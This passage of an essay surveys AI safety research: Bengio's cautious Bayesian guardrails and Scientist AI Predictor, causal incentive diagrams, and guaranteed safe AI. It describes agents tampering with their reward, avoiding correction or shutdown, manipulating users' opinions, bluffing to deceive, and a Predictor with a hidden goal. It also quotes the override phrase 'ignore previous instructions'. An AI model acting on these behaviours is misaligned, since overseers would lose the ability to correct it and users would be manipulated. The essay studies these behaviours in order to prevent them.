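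The guarantee does not cover misspecification. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a fair coin and a system that considers only two possibilities, that the coin is biased towards heads or that it is equally biased towards tails. The system's posterior swings for ever between near-certainty in one bias and near-certainty in the other.

Independent data are unrealistic for an agent, because its actions affect what it observes next. With dependent data, the true theory may never have the largest posterior, but its posterior is unlikely to fall to a small fraction of its prior. For any small number δ, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's posterior never falls below δ times its prior. If its prior is 10% and δ is 5%, there is at least a 95% chance that its posterior never falls below 0.5%.

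The guardrail for dependent data therefore uses a set of theories instead of one. It ranks all the theories from most to least probable and keeps each one whose posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of that theory and those ranked above it. Its risk estimate for an action is the highest risk that any of the kept theories predicts. If α is smaller than δ times the true theory's prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ this estimate is never below the true risk, however long the system runs and whatever actions it considers.

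At the waterworks, with the original posteriors, an α of 0.004 keeps all three theories, so the guardrail uses the 3% risk and refuses. An α of 0.1 drops the hardy strain, so the highest remaining risk is 0.2% and the guardrail approves. A cruder bound in the same paper doesn't need a set of theories. It divides the largest product by δ times the true theory's prior, which here gives 0.0015 / (0.05 × 0.1) = 30%. In other cases the result exceeds 100% and is useless.

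Choosing α is difficult because nobody knows the true theory's prior. If a system started with a billion equally probable theories, a 95% guarantee would require an α below one in 20 billion. With a threshold that low, some theory that predicts disaster would probably remain under consideration for almost any action. Bengio and colleagues put overcaution first among their open problems.

They also consider an agent that tampers with the record of harm. In one theory, the harm variable might be 1 when harm has occurred, and in another, when somebody *records* harm. As long as the recording works, both theories fit the data equally well, so more data won't help identify the right one. But a small enough α will very probably keep both in the set. If the correct theory counts tampering as a harm, the guardrail can then block the first attempt, before any recording has gone wrong.

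### An experiment with exploding slot machines

Bengio and colleagues tested the rules on a simulated slot machine with ten levers. Each lever has some of ten features, which the agent can see. A hidden list determines which features pay. A lever's average payout is the number of paying features it has, with random noise added to each pull. The agent starts with equal probabilities for all 1,024 possible lists and updates them after every pull. An episode lasts up to 25 pulls, but it ends early if a single payout exceeds a threshold, which makes the machine explode. The agent seeks high payouts even though they cause the explosion, as when a company's profits conflict with safety.

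The experiment compared the two cautious guardrails over 10,000 episodes with one that used the average risk and one that used the true theory. Even the guardrail that used the true theory allowed many explosions when the risk limit was 10% per pull. This is unsurprising, since 25 pulls with a 10% risk each have a 93% chance of at least one explosion. The guardrail that used the average risk prevented every explosion when the limit was strict enough, but with looser limits it allowed many and usually earned less than the one that used the true theory.

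When α was close to 1, the guardrail for dependent data rarely blocked anything, and explosions were frequent. When α was close to 0, it blocked almost every pull, so there were few explosions but little reward. At values in between, it did roughly as well as the average, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The rule for independent data, whose assumptions this experiment breaks, was about as restrictive as the dependent-data guardrail at a very low α.

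So caution had no clear advantage over averaging in this experiment. A 95% guarantee would require an α below about 0.00005 (5% of 1/1,024), and in that range the guardrail allows almost nothing. The setup also favored the guardrails, because the true theory was always on the list and a computer could calculate every posterior exactly.

Neither is possible for the real world, so Bengio would train a neural network to estimate the posterior. In the 2024 essay he distinguishes three errors the network could make. It could give slightly inaccurate probabilities, which more training can fix. It could give weight to a wrong theory, which mostly makes the system too careful. The dangerous error is missing a plausible theory altogether. This is hard to detect because a network that gives a theory almost no probability will almost never generate it for checking. Bengio suggests searching more widely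 through possible theories, and training the system on the scientific literature so that it misses only theories that people have missed too. The agent proposing the actions could also learn to exploit errors in the network's estimates.

### Separating what people say from what is true

Two years later, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) described a fuller design built around one trained network, the Predictor. For any statement y and context x, the Predictor outputs Q(y | x), its estimate of the posterior probability that y is true.

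Before training, software rewrites all the data so that each record is a true statement. Measurements, computed results and proven theorems can stand as facts. Nearly everything else becomes a record that some source asserted something, with the place and date. The Flat Earth Society's claim that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward becomes a record that its FAQ stated this in 2025, which is true even though the claim is false. "Hello!" becomes a record that somebody said hello. Bengio and colleagues, who call this step contextualisation, specify what the software must achieve but do not supply an algorithm.

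The next step encourages the Predictor to make its own estimate of whether disputed claims are true. Whenever a record states that source S asserted X, training must include "X is true" among the possible explanations for the assertion. The truth of X is a hidden variable, which means the data do not contain its value. For example, a real property of a chemical compound can explain papers, patents and laboratory notes in several languages, so a model that includes the property accounts for them more compactly than one that treats each document separately.

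For instance, a company's press office might announce success for 90% of the drugs that work and 60% of those that don't. If half of its drugs work, it announces success 75% of the time, so an AI that imitates the press office will usually announce success. The probability that a drug works, given such an announcement, is (0.5 × 0.9) / 0.75 = 60%. A user of the Scientist AI could ask for either probability, because "the company will announce that the drug works" and "the drug works" are different statements.

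This depends on "X is true" keeping its ordinary meaning inside the network. The phrase could come to mean something like "most people would say X", at least on subjects where the data contain few direct measurements. Bengio and colleagues explicitly assume that the ordinary meaning will prevail with enough varied data. They propose to test this by checking whether the Predictor's answers stay consistent across paraphrases, translations and contradictions. They also intend to train the Predictor from scratch instead of starting from a language model that has already learned to imitate people.

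### The Predictor and the Explainer

The Predictor can answer in a single pass through the network, which is fast but can be unreliable on unfamiliar questions. For harder questions, it works with a second network, the Explainer, which proposes hidden statements that might be relevant to the answer. The Predictor estimates how probable those statements are and what each combination would imply, and the system averages the results over several sets of proposals.

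If someone asks whether a mathematical conjecture is true, the Explainer could propose a sketch of a proof, and the Predictor would estimate the probability that each step holds. A good sketch can justify much more confidence than a direct guess. The system can also show the sketch to the user. Bengio and colleagues think this makes deception harder, because a misleading explanation would have to be consistent with the probabilities the Predictor gives to many related statements, and training penalises inconsistencies among them.

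They acknowledge that this does not fully solve the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which is how to get a network to report what it has represented internally. The Explainer uses only statements that can be put into words, and the network might represent something that is never expressed that way.

### Training that ignores consequences

The training objective measures how far the Predictor's answers are from the exact posterior given a fixed set of data, and equals zero only when the two match everywhere. Bengio and colleagues also require that nothing in training reward, penalise or select a Predictor for what happens when people use its answers. They call this consequence-invariant training. The Predictor can still learn to forecast the consequences of actions, including the consequences of publishing its own forecasts.

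The requirement excludes reinforcement learning from real-world results, and also some practices that look harmless. Suppose developers release several versions of a forecasting system and keep the one whose forecasts come true most often. A forecast that a bank will fail can start a run on the bank and so come true. Selecting for success after release could therefore favour a version whose forecasts cause the events they predict. Under Bengio's rules, developers must choose between versions using only the fixed data. A later training run can include data on what happened after release, but only as ordinary records.

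Bengio and colleagues define consequence invariance by imagining that future events are relabelled in ways that leave the past and the prior unchanged, such as swapping heads and tails for a coin that nobody has tossed yet. Training is consequence-invariant if such a swap does not change how it updates the Predictor. Training that favoured a Predictor for making the coin come up heads would not meet this definition, because after the swap it would have to favour tails.

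One of their examples is a marker that moves left or right along a line, where the published forecast sets the probability of a move to the right, within limits. Any forecast within those limits is accurate, because it makes itself true. A predictor with a hidden goal could therefore steer the marker to a chosen point by forecasting "right" whenever the marker is to the left of the point and "left" whenever it is to the right. A predictor that respects the symmetry between left and right cannot steer the marker to a point on one side, since any pull towards that point comes with an equal pull towards its mirror image. It could still steer the marker to the midpoint, which is its own mirror image.

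Bengio and colleagues prove that the exact posterior has this kind of symmetry, but a partly trained Predictor can lack it simply because its errors are lopsided. They leave open exactly how the mathematical condition relates to the requirement that training contain no signal from consequences.

### The guardrail in the 2026 design

Some component still has to take consequences into account, or the system would publish dangerous answers as readily as safe ones. That job belongs to ordinary code around the Predictor, which people can read and audit. When several forecasts would each make themselves true, this code chooses between them by explicit criteria, such as which is safest. Before it releases an answer or allows an action, it asks the Predictor for the probability of a specified harm if it goes ahead and if it abstains. It abstains when going ahead would raise the log-odds of harm by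 α or more. (Log-odds are the logarithm of p / (1 − p), and this α is a different quantity from the one in the 2024 rule.)

If the waterworks used this guardrail, the risk from cutting the dose would be the average, 0.28%. Suppose the risk from leaving the dose alone is 0.1%. Cutting the dose would then multiply the odds of an outbreak by about 2.8 and raise the log-odds by about 1.03. The guardrail would block the cut if α were 0.5 and allow it if α were 1.5. The 2026 guardrail's caution therefore comes from the choice of α, whereas the 2024 rule's comes from searching for a cautious theory. The designers are supposed to set α low enough to allow for errors in the Predictor's estimates.

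It also assumes that abstaining is the safe option. This is usually true for a system that answers questions, but a waterworks cannot simply stop, so an agent running one would need some other safe default.

### The chance of training a dangerous Predictor

A Predictor that matched the posterior exactly would have no agenda of its own, but no real network will match it exactly. Training might therefore produce an imperfect Predictor whose errors happen to help bring about some harmful event H, such as the system copying itself to an outside server. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if using it behind its guardrail raises the log-odds of H by more than a chosen threshold, compared with a system that never answers anything. Their theorem holds at every step of training:

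probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell

The Predictors that random initialisation could produce can be grouped into narrow bands by their training loss, meaning how far they are from the posterior. R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any of these bands. C_bad limits how much training can increase the dangerous fraction within a band. At every step, that fraction must be at most C_bad times its value at initialisation.

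If at most one Predictor in a billion is dangerous in any band, and training multiplies that fraction by at most 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million. If one in 100 is dangerous and training can multiply the fraction by 100, the bound is 100%, so the theorem provides no reassurance.

The proof is short. Within each band, the dangerous fraction during training is at most C_bad times the initial fraction, which is at most R_shell. Averaging over the bands gives the result. The theorem assumes that a finite C_bad exists, and nobody can calculate C_bad or R_shell in practice. The case for the system's safety therefore depends on informal arguments that both numbers are small.

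The argument about R_shell is that serious harm requires many coordinated mistakes. In one of the paper's examples, the Predictor guards a mental-health chatbot, and H is severe harm to 100 initially healthy users. To let this happen, the Predictor might have to misjudge 100 critical messages for each user, or 10,000 in all. If 1% of Predictors would make any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the fraction that made all of them would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

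Bengio and colleagues offer this example only to give a sense of scale, and the theorem does not assume that mistakes are independent. But the example does, and it is reassuring almost entirely for that reason. If one misunderstanding, say of how a vulnerable person writes, caused all 10,000 mistakes together, the fraction would be 1%. Neural networks often make related mistakes on related inputs, because the same internal features affect many answers. Bengio and colleagues reply that a shared misunderstanding would have to match the particular harm and survive training that penalises inconsistency, which is plausible, but they do not quantify it.

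Their argument about C_bad is that training contains no signal about consequences, so it does not directly favour dangerous Predictors over equally accurate safe ones. It could still favour them by accident if they shared a feature that training responds to. An appendix proves a sharper bound, in which the dangerous fraction shrinks exponentially with the number of possible queries. This bound further assumes, among other things, that dangerous errors are not concentrated among those that training barely penalises.

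Experiments could refute these claims more easily than confirm them. If researchers trained many Predictors and found many dangerous ones with similar losses, they could reject the claim that R_shell is small. Finding none would prove little, since a fraction of one in a million is easy to miss. Random initialisation almost never produces a network as accurate as a trained one, so the low-loss bands, which matter most, are also the hardest to sample.

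Readers who doubt that C_bad is small can rely on a simpler result. As computing power grows and the Predictor approaches the exact posterior, the system becomes as safe as a guardrail using the exact posterior. But that guardrail has to be good enough over a whole deployment, which checking answers one at a time does not ensure. If 100 answers each raised the log-odds of harm by 0.05 and the increases added up, the odds would rise by a factor of about 150.

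LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) summarises the result for the public by saying that, under clearly stated conditions, the chance of training a dangerous system is extremely small. It adds that accuracy and safety do not trade off, because the honesty that makes the Predictor useful also makes deception unlikely. Both claims go beyond the theorem and depend on the informal arguments about how rare dangerous Predictors are and how little training favours them.

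### What the safety case leaves out

The 2026 argument covers one danger, a Predictor that acts as though it had a hidden goal. Bengio and colleagues explicitly set aside:

- honest mistakes that result from too little data or computing power;
- hazards that the exact posterior itself would underestimate, because the data do not reveal them;
- people who deliberately use an honest Predictor to do harm;
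- a prior or a data set that somebody has designed to steer the results;
- hostile queries, including hidden instructions in documents the system reads;
- agents that developers build on top of the Predictor;
- several Predictors that interact with one another.

The design is expected to help the Predictor resist hidden instructions. A web page containing "ignore previous instructions" would reach it as a record that somebody wrote those words, not as a command. But this is a prediction about software that does not exist yet, and an attacker could target the software that converts text into these records.

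The exclusion of agents matters most for control, because companies mainly want systems that act. LawZero's answer is to use the Predictor first as a guardrail for other companies' agents. If the Predictor is honest and well informed, it could block a harmful action whatever goals the agent has. The system's safety would depend on how accurately the Predictor estimates harm, and a capable agent would have an incentive to find actions that the Predictor wrongly rates as safe. Critics also doubt that anyone can separate prediction from the pursuit of goals, or build such a system soon enough and cheaply enough to compete.

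### Progress so far

The 2026 paper reports no trained system, and in late November 2026 LawZero's *Research* page listed none either. The experiment described on that page used existing language models from the Llama, Olmo and Qwen families. The researchers disturbed a model's internal activity while it processed one sentence of a text, and the models could easily identify the sentence. Some training methods cause similar disturbances, so the researchers discuss whether a model could use them to detect that it is being trained. That possibility matters for safety tests of ordinary models, but the experiment is not evidence that the Scientist AI works.

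According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. LawZero (2026) announced in July that the chipmaker NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating core components. LawZero started with US$30 million, according to The Logic's *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research*. Canada and Germany have since jointly committed up to $300 million, according to PR Newswire's *LawZero 获加拿大与德国最高 3 亿美元联合资助承诺*.

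## Using causal diagrams to find and remove unwanted incentives

Bengio's requirement that training never reward a predictor for its effects on the world is a rule about incentives. Tom Everitt, Ryan Carey and others in the Causal Incentives Working Group have a general method for finding an AI system's incentives before anyone builds it. They draw a causal graph of the system and its surroundings, then look for paths by which its decisions could raise its own score. In an Alignment Forum post, Everitt, Fox and colleagues argue that incentives help predict a system's behaviour even when nobody fully understands its internal workings.

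Decision analysts had long used similar graphs to help people make good decisions. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) used them to work out what a machine trained on a given objective would do.

### How to read the diagrams

A causal influence diagram is a causal graph without loops and with three kinds of node. Decision nodes are the agent's choices, utility nodes are what it maximises, and structure nodes are everything else. An arrow from a variable into a decision node means that the agent knows the variable's value when it chooses. If the designer adds probabilities for the background variables and a rule for every node except the decision, the result is a structural causal model that lacks only the decision rule. The agent supplies this rule, called its policy, and the analysis assumes that it picks one that maximises expected utility.

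The group's introductory example is Mr Jones, who decides whether to turn on his sprinkler and wants green grass. The weather affects the forecast and the grass, and the sprinkler affects the grass too. Before he decides, Mr Jones sees the forecast and whether his newspaper has arrived. *Agent Incentives* covers four properties that a variable in such a graph can have:

- *value of information*, if the agent could do better by observing the variable before deciding;
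- a *response incentive*, if under every optimal policy some change to the variable would change the decision;
- *value of control*, if the agent could do better by setting the variable itself;
- an *instrumental control incentive*, if the agent's decision affects its utility by way of the variable.

Each property has a test that uses only the graph. The test for value of information checks for an open path, which can run against the arrows as well as along them because effects are evidence of their causes, as wet ground is of rain. Observing the middle variable of a chain, or a common cause of two variables, closes the path through it. A common effect closes a path unless the agent observes that effect or something downstream of it. The other tests use directed paths, which only follow the arrows. Two of them require pruning the graph first by deleting the arrow into the decision from any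 observation that carries no useful information, such as the newspaper.

| Property of X | What the graph must contain | Variables that pass in Mr Jones's graph |
|---|---|---|
| Value of information | An open path from X to the utility, given the decision and the agent's other observations | Weather, forecast |
| Response incentive | A directed path from X to the decision, after pruning | Weather, forecast |
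| Value of control | A directed path from X to the utility, after pruning | Weather, forecast, grass |
| Instrumental control incentive | A directed path from the decision through X to the utility | Grass |

Mr Jones would gain from controlling the weather, but his sprinkler has no effect on it, so he has no instrumental control incentive for it. Instrumental control incentives are usually the most important of the four for the control problem, because they cover the things an agent can influence and might gain from influencing.

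Whether a response incentive is good or bad depends on the variable. People want a machine to respond to its off switch, but they may not want a university's grade predictor to respond to an applicant's race. In an example from *Agent Incentives*, the predictor sees each applicant's high school and gender but not their race. Race affects which school applicants attend, and the school affects their education and so their later grades. Race therefore passes the test for a response incentive, through the school. Gender fails the test because it has no effect on grades, even though the predictor sees it. Hiding the school removes the incentive to respond to race, but race then gains value of information, so a predictor that later got access to race would use it.

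### What a missing path proves

Everitt and colleagues prove that all four tests are sound and complete for graphs with a single decision. A test is sound if the incentives it rules out are absent from every model that fits the graph. The test for instrumental control incentives is sound because the decision can change X only if a directed path leads from the decision to X, and changing X can affect the utility only if a directed path leads from X to the utility. If either path is missing, the decision cannot affect the utility through X.

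A test is complete if every incentive it fails to rule out is present in at least one model that fits the graph. No other test can then correctly rule out more incentives from the graph alone.

If the graph is right, a missing path rules out an incentive, but a path that is present shows only that an incentive is possible. For example, an arrow from posts to opinions means that posts may affect opinions, but the real effect could be zero. The tests also don't measure how strong an incentive is, though a designer can apply them before knowing any of the numbers.

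### A recommender that gains by changing opinions

*Agent Incentives* applies the tests to software that chooses a series of posts for a user to maximise clicks. The software has a model of the user's original opinions. The posts affect clicks directly, because people click on what interests them, and indirectly, by changing the user's opinions, which in turn affect clicks. Because of this indirect path, the software may have an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinions. Russell warned about this behaviour in social media.

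Some invented numbers show how the incentive works. Suppose the user starts out moderate, and the software can show 100 balanced posts or 100 angry ones. A moderate user clicks on 30 of the balanced posts or 20 of the angry ones. The balanced posts don't change the user's opinions, but the angry posts together have a 50% chance of polarising the user, who would then click on 60 of them. The expected number of clicks is 30 for the balanced posts and 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 60 = 40 for the angry ones, so the software picks the angry ones.

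The formal definition of the incentive compares these 40 clicks with a counterfactual. If the software showed the angry posts but the user's opinions were as they would have been after the balanced ones, it would get 20 clicks. The two figures differ, so the software has an instrumental control incentive on opinions.

The remedy is to change the objective. A separate model predicts how many clicks the posts would get if the user still held their original opinions, and the software maximises that prediction instead of the real clicks. The angry series now scores 20 and the balanced one 30, so the software picks the balanced one. In the new graph, no path leads from changed opinions to the utility.

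Everitt and colleagues suggest training the model to predict the clicks each post would get if the user saw that post alone. If engineers instead trained it on ordinary records of people who had read the whole angry series, it would predict 40 clicks, because half of those people became polarised while reading it. The incentive would then return unnoticed. The remedy takes users' starting opinions as given, so a user who arrives polarised will still get angry posts.

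### Keeping an agent from rewriting its reward

An agent could also interfere with whatever computes its reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) studies this in a small grid world where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Two settings, one for rocks and one for diamonds, determine whether each object counts as +1 or −1. The designers want diamonds, but the settings initially reward rocks. The settings switch to the intended values if the agent passes the user, and the agent can also flip them by standing on them.

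A standard agent maximises the reward it will actually receive, the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₜ) over future times t, where Sₜ is the state of the world and Θₜ is the reward function in force at that time. The diagram has a path from the agent's actions through Θₜ to the reward. The agent's best plan is to put both settings at +1 and collect everything.

The proposed remedy is to judge future plans by the *current* reward function. At time k the agent maximises the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₖ), and it cannot change Θₖ, because its action comes too late. Flipping the settings no longer makes a plan look better. But the agent's behaviour still depends on whether its plans allow for later changes to its reward function:

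| Agent | What it does in the grid world |
|---|---|
| Standard | Sets both settings to +1 and collects rocks and diamonds |
| Uses the current reward function and plans for changes to it | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| Uses the current reward function and ignores possible changes | Does not avoid the user, and collects diamonds |
| Treats the intended reward as unknown and learns about it | Goes to the user as soon as possible, then collects diamonds |

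The agent that plans for changes avoids correction, because a correction would make it start collecting diamonds, which is a loss under its current reward function. The agent that ignores changes plans as if its current reward function will last forever, so it has no reason to avoid the user. If it is corrected, it makes its next plans using the new reward function. It has no reason to seek correction either, so if the user were out of its way, it would keep collecting rocks.

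The last agent in the table works like the robot in an assistance game. The diagram shows that, under certain assumptions, the agent's only incentive regarding the user's feedback is to make that feedback more informative. This is usually welcome, but Everitt and colleagues point out that forceful interrogation is also informative. The agent also depends heavily on the designer's account of how feedback relates to what the user wants. If that account is wrong, the agent may dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative.

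All these results depend on the causal diagram lacking certain arrows. For example, they assume that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's own actions. If other agents could inspect the reward function, an agent might gain by rewriting its own to convince them that it will cooperate. Everitt and colleagues say that such assumptions would be easy to miss without a causal diagram. Missing one would matter most for a system like I. J. Good's self-improving machine.

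An agent can also feed its reward function false information without changing the function itself. For example, a self-driving car could exploit a bug in its GPS receiver to appear to have arrived. One remedy is to base the reward on the agent's own beliefs about the world. The car needs accurate beliefs to plan its route, so it gets no reward from a GPS reading it knows to be false. This only works if the reward function can interpret the agent's beliefs correctly, which is hard when those beliefs are the internal state of a neural network. None of these designs helps with choosing a good reward function.

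### Leaving some effects out of the objective

The recommender's new objective is one application of a general method. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to damage by deliberate action, as a user's political beliefs are. Because nobody wants to specify which beliefs the recommender should encourage, Farquhar and colleagues propose removing its incentive to influence beliefs at all.

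A path-specific objective credits an action only for effects that do not pass through the delicate variable Z. To score an action, the designer calculates the reward the action would bring if Z had developed as it would under some default action. The default can come from a trusted policy, a forecast of how Z usually changes, or keeping Z at its starting value.

In one example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path gives a reward of 1 and the short path gives 10, but a person is standing on the short path, beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. An agent with a path-specific objective that holds the person's position fixed treats the short path as blocked whatever it does. It gains nothing by pushing the person, so it takes the long path.

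If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent does take the short path. Farquhar and colleagues consider this flexibility an advantage. But the method only removes the agent's incentive to do damage. It doesn't give the agent any reason to be careful, so one that acts at random 10% of the time will sometimes push the person in by accident and then benefit from it.

They therefore add a third condition, that the delicate variable be stable, meaning that ordinary behaviour not aimed at changing it is unlikely to do harm. A simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article shows why. Users became more interested in whatever they saw. Path-specific objectives slowed this drift in preferences with little loss of accuracy but did not stop it, and even a recommender that chose articles at random caused some drift. A recommender with no incentive to radicalise users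 will still do so if the posts they find most interesting also happen to radicalise them.

*MONA* (2025) applies the same test to a method for training agents on tasks with many steps. The agent chooses each action for its immediate reward and for the approval of an overseer, who can take later consequences into account. The paper proves that, when choosing an action, such an agent has no instrumental control incentive on later states or rewards, whereas an agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning has one on all of them. The MONA agent therefore gains nothing from setting up a trick now that would raise its reward several steps later, although it can still gain by influencing the approval it gets for the current step.

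### Intention and deception

An incentive belongs to a situation, and people also want to know why a machine did what it did. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, define intention with a counterfactual. An agent intends to cause an outcome if some other action would have been just as good for it, had that action been guaranteed to cause the outcome too. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. If he were going to get the money anyway, he would not light the fire, so he intends to get the money. If the car were going to be destroyed anyway, he would still light it, so he does not intend to destroy the car. (The full definition also handles people who act for several reasons at once.)

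The graphical test for intent is the same as for an instrumental control incentive. An agent can intend an outcome only if a directed path leads from its decision through that outcome to its utility. An agent can therefore also intend useful steps toward its goal, as when a coffee-fetching robot resists being switched off.

Ward and colleagues also give a version that requires no knowledge of the agent's goals. An experimenter guarantees the outcome and watches whether the agent changes its behaviour. Ward and colleagues apply this test to agents that other researchers had trained on the video game CoinRun. One agent had trained only on levels with the coin at the far end. When those researchers put the coin directly in front of this agent, it still went to the end, so getting the coin was not enough to explain its behaviour. An agent that had trained with coins in many places did change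 course.

They also tried the test on GPT-4, a language model from 2023. When a user reported a possible heart attack and asked about taking aspirin, GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help instead of treating themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. Under the definition, this change means that GPT-4 had intended its first answer to get the user an ambulance.

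Another result was less plausible. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make C-4. But besides establishing that the user already knew how, the added sentence named the explosive in plain English. It is hard to fix one outcome in a prompt without changing anything else, so such results are weak evidence of what a language model intends.

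To deceive is to intentionally cause a false belief in somebody else. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) gives an example with a defender who is usually strong but sometimes weak. The opponent attacks only if the defender retreats, so the defender's best policy is always to defend, which makes it look strong even when it is weak. If the opponent were certain to hold back whatever the defender did, the defender would be content to follow the honest policy of retreating whenever it was weak. This shows that the defender bluffs with the intention of preventing an attack. Like the definition of intention, this definition of deception refers only to behaviour, so a machine can meet it without any inner experience of lying.

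### Harm

A guardrail that blocks harmful actions needs a definition of harm that does more than count bad outcomes. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) compares two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One cures 60% and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. The other cures 80% and kills 20%. With either treatment, 80% of patients survive, but doctors prefer the first because the second kills some patients who would have lived without it.

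They define the harm of an action as how much better off the person would have been under a default action, counting zero if they would have been no better off:

harm = E[max(0, utility under the default − actual utility)]

Expected harm is an average over what would have happened to this person, given what did happen. If the default is no treatment and survival is worth 1, the treatment that never kills has an expected harm of 0. The other has an expected harm of 0.1, because it kills 20% of patients and half of those would have survived without it. Its expected benefit is 0.4, because half of the 80% it cures would otherwise have died. Benefit minus harm is 0.3 for both treatments, so a machine that maximises expected utility is indifferent between them. Richens and colleagues propose that it subtract an extra penalty λ for each unit of harm. With λ = 1, the treatment that never kills scores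 0.8 and the other scores 0.7.

The definition is hard to apply for two reasons. First, somebody has to choose the default. A doctor who withholds a standard drug does no harm compared with no treatment, but a lot compared with normal practice. Second, harm is counterfactual, so even a perfect trial may not determine it, though bounds are sometimes enough. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) considers software that narrows down the answers a human expert chooses from. The software does harm when an expert who would have been right alone gets the answer wrong when using it. Under certain assumptions, observational data can bound the average harm, so designers can keep it below a chosen limit.

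Not everyone accepts this account of harm. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) contrasts it with a causal account, on which a decision harms a person if it is a cause of harm to them. The two accounts can give different answers when, for example, a second machine would have done the same damage anyway. The paper defines harm relative to the AI's internal model of the world, which may differ from its overseers' model.

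### When the diagram does not fit the system

Every guarantee in this approach depends on the graph being right. OpenAI intended to isolate the agents in its July 2026 hacking test from one another. A diagram based on that design would have had no arrow from one agent's messages to another's actions, so tests on the diagram would have ruled out incentives that the real set-up allowed. Everitt and colleagues reply that designers often know the important arrows because they chose the agent's inputs and objective themselves. That is a good answer for the recommender's objective, but a weaker one for an agent with internet access, because nobody can list all its possible effects.

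*A Causal Markov Condition for Value* (2026) provides an algorithm for adding utility nodes, and the arrows into them, to a causal graph. The modeller must still supply the graph and an account of which variables have value of their own.

A second assumption is that the agent behaves optimally for the stated objective. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) objects that influence diagrams only describe incentives, and that an incentive changes an agent's behaviour only if it enters the agent's decision problem. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues had acknowledged that these incentives matter mainly for systems capable enough to act on them, and left open whether acting on them would require advanced causal reasoning. On their view, the analysis should become more relevant as training gets better at finding high-scoring actions.

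But a capable network may have learned to pursue something other than its training objective. The CoinRun agent was good at the game and still ignored the coin once it was in a new place. A diagram of the intended objective would have shown an incentive to get the coin, but not one to run to the end of the level. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions* explicitly leaves this problem aside. The diagrams can show that an objective is dangerous, but not that a network trained on it is safe.

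The tests also cover only one decision by one agent, while real systems make many decisions and contain many parts. Everitt, Fox and colleagues mention a common design in which one component, the actor, chooses actions and another, the critic, scores them by predicting the reward. The actor behaves as if it had an incentive to control its environment, but the single-agent test finds none. The group has extended some of its results to several decisions. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (Benthall and Lujan, 2026) provides causal models that engineers can assemble from smaller parts. These models can include limits on an agent's memory because they do not assume that it forms its beliefs rationally, but so far they cover only a single agent.

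### Why few people have used them

Carey (2024), one of the method's inventors, concludes in his doctoral thesis, *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, that the concepts have made safety problems clearer and helped other theorists, but that only a handful of projects have tried to use them in practice. To apply a path-specific objective to a real recommender, engineers would need either the system's own causal model of how it manipulates users or data on how users' preferences develop naturally. The leading systems do not use explicit causal models, the data may be expensive, and the safer system might perform worse.

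There is some theoretical evidence that agents that cope with many changes to their environment must have learned its causal structure. Carey doubts that this helps much yet, because real systems do not cope with every change, and what they have learned is spread across millions of weights that people cannot easily read.

Measuring the strength of an incentive is even harder. In the invented recommender example, the software would get the 20 clicks if the angry posts had the same effect on every user's opinions as the balanced posts. But the angry posts polarise half of the users, and nobody can observe how those users would have clicked on the angry posts without being polarised. Engineers would have to rely on a simulation or extra assumptions.

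Most work since the thesis has also been theoretical. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses causal influence diagrams to formalise the problem of getting a network to report what it knows, which Bengio's Explainer only partly solves. *MONA* is closer to practice because it uses the diagrams to justify a way of training agents. Carey recommends more work that starts from a safety problem and uses incentive concepts where they help, as he did in his study of whether an agent will let people shut it down.

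## Building the machine on an explicit model that people can check

Because causal diagrams cannot guarantee how a trained network will behave, the software engineer David Dalrymple and others would check the network's proposed actions against a written model of the relevant part of the world.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, including Russell and Bengio, 2024) sets out the general scheme. It starts from the limits of testing, which can find failures but cannot show that none remain. Testers examined ChatGPT for months before its release, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day. A car that drives a million miles without an accident probably has a low accident rate, but that rate may rise if other drivers get used to the car and drive more aggressively around it. The paper compares AI to bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed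 within ten years, and better theory later cut the failure rate to under 0.4% a decade.

### A model, a specification and a verifier

A guaranteed safe system has three parts besides the AI itself:

- a *world model*, which predicts what the AI's outputs would do to the world;
- a *safety specification*, which defines mathematically which effects are acceptable;
- a *verifier*, which proves a limit on the probability of breaking the specification.

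The result is a statement of the form

P(specification broken | the AI's behaviour, the world model) ≤ δ

where δ is a risk that society has agreed to accept. The AI can be a network that nobody understands, because the proof concerns only its outputs and their effects. The model may also be much simpler than the AI, just as the rules of chess are much shorter than a program that plays chess well.

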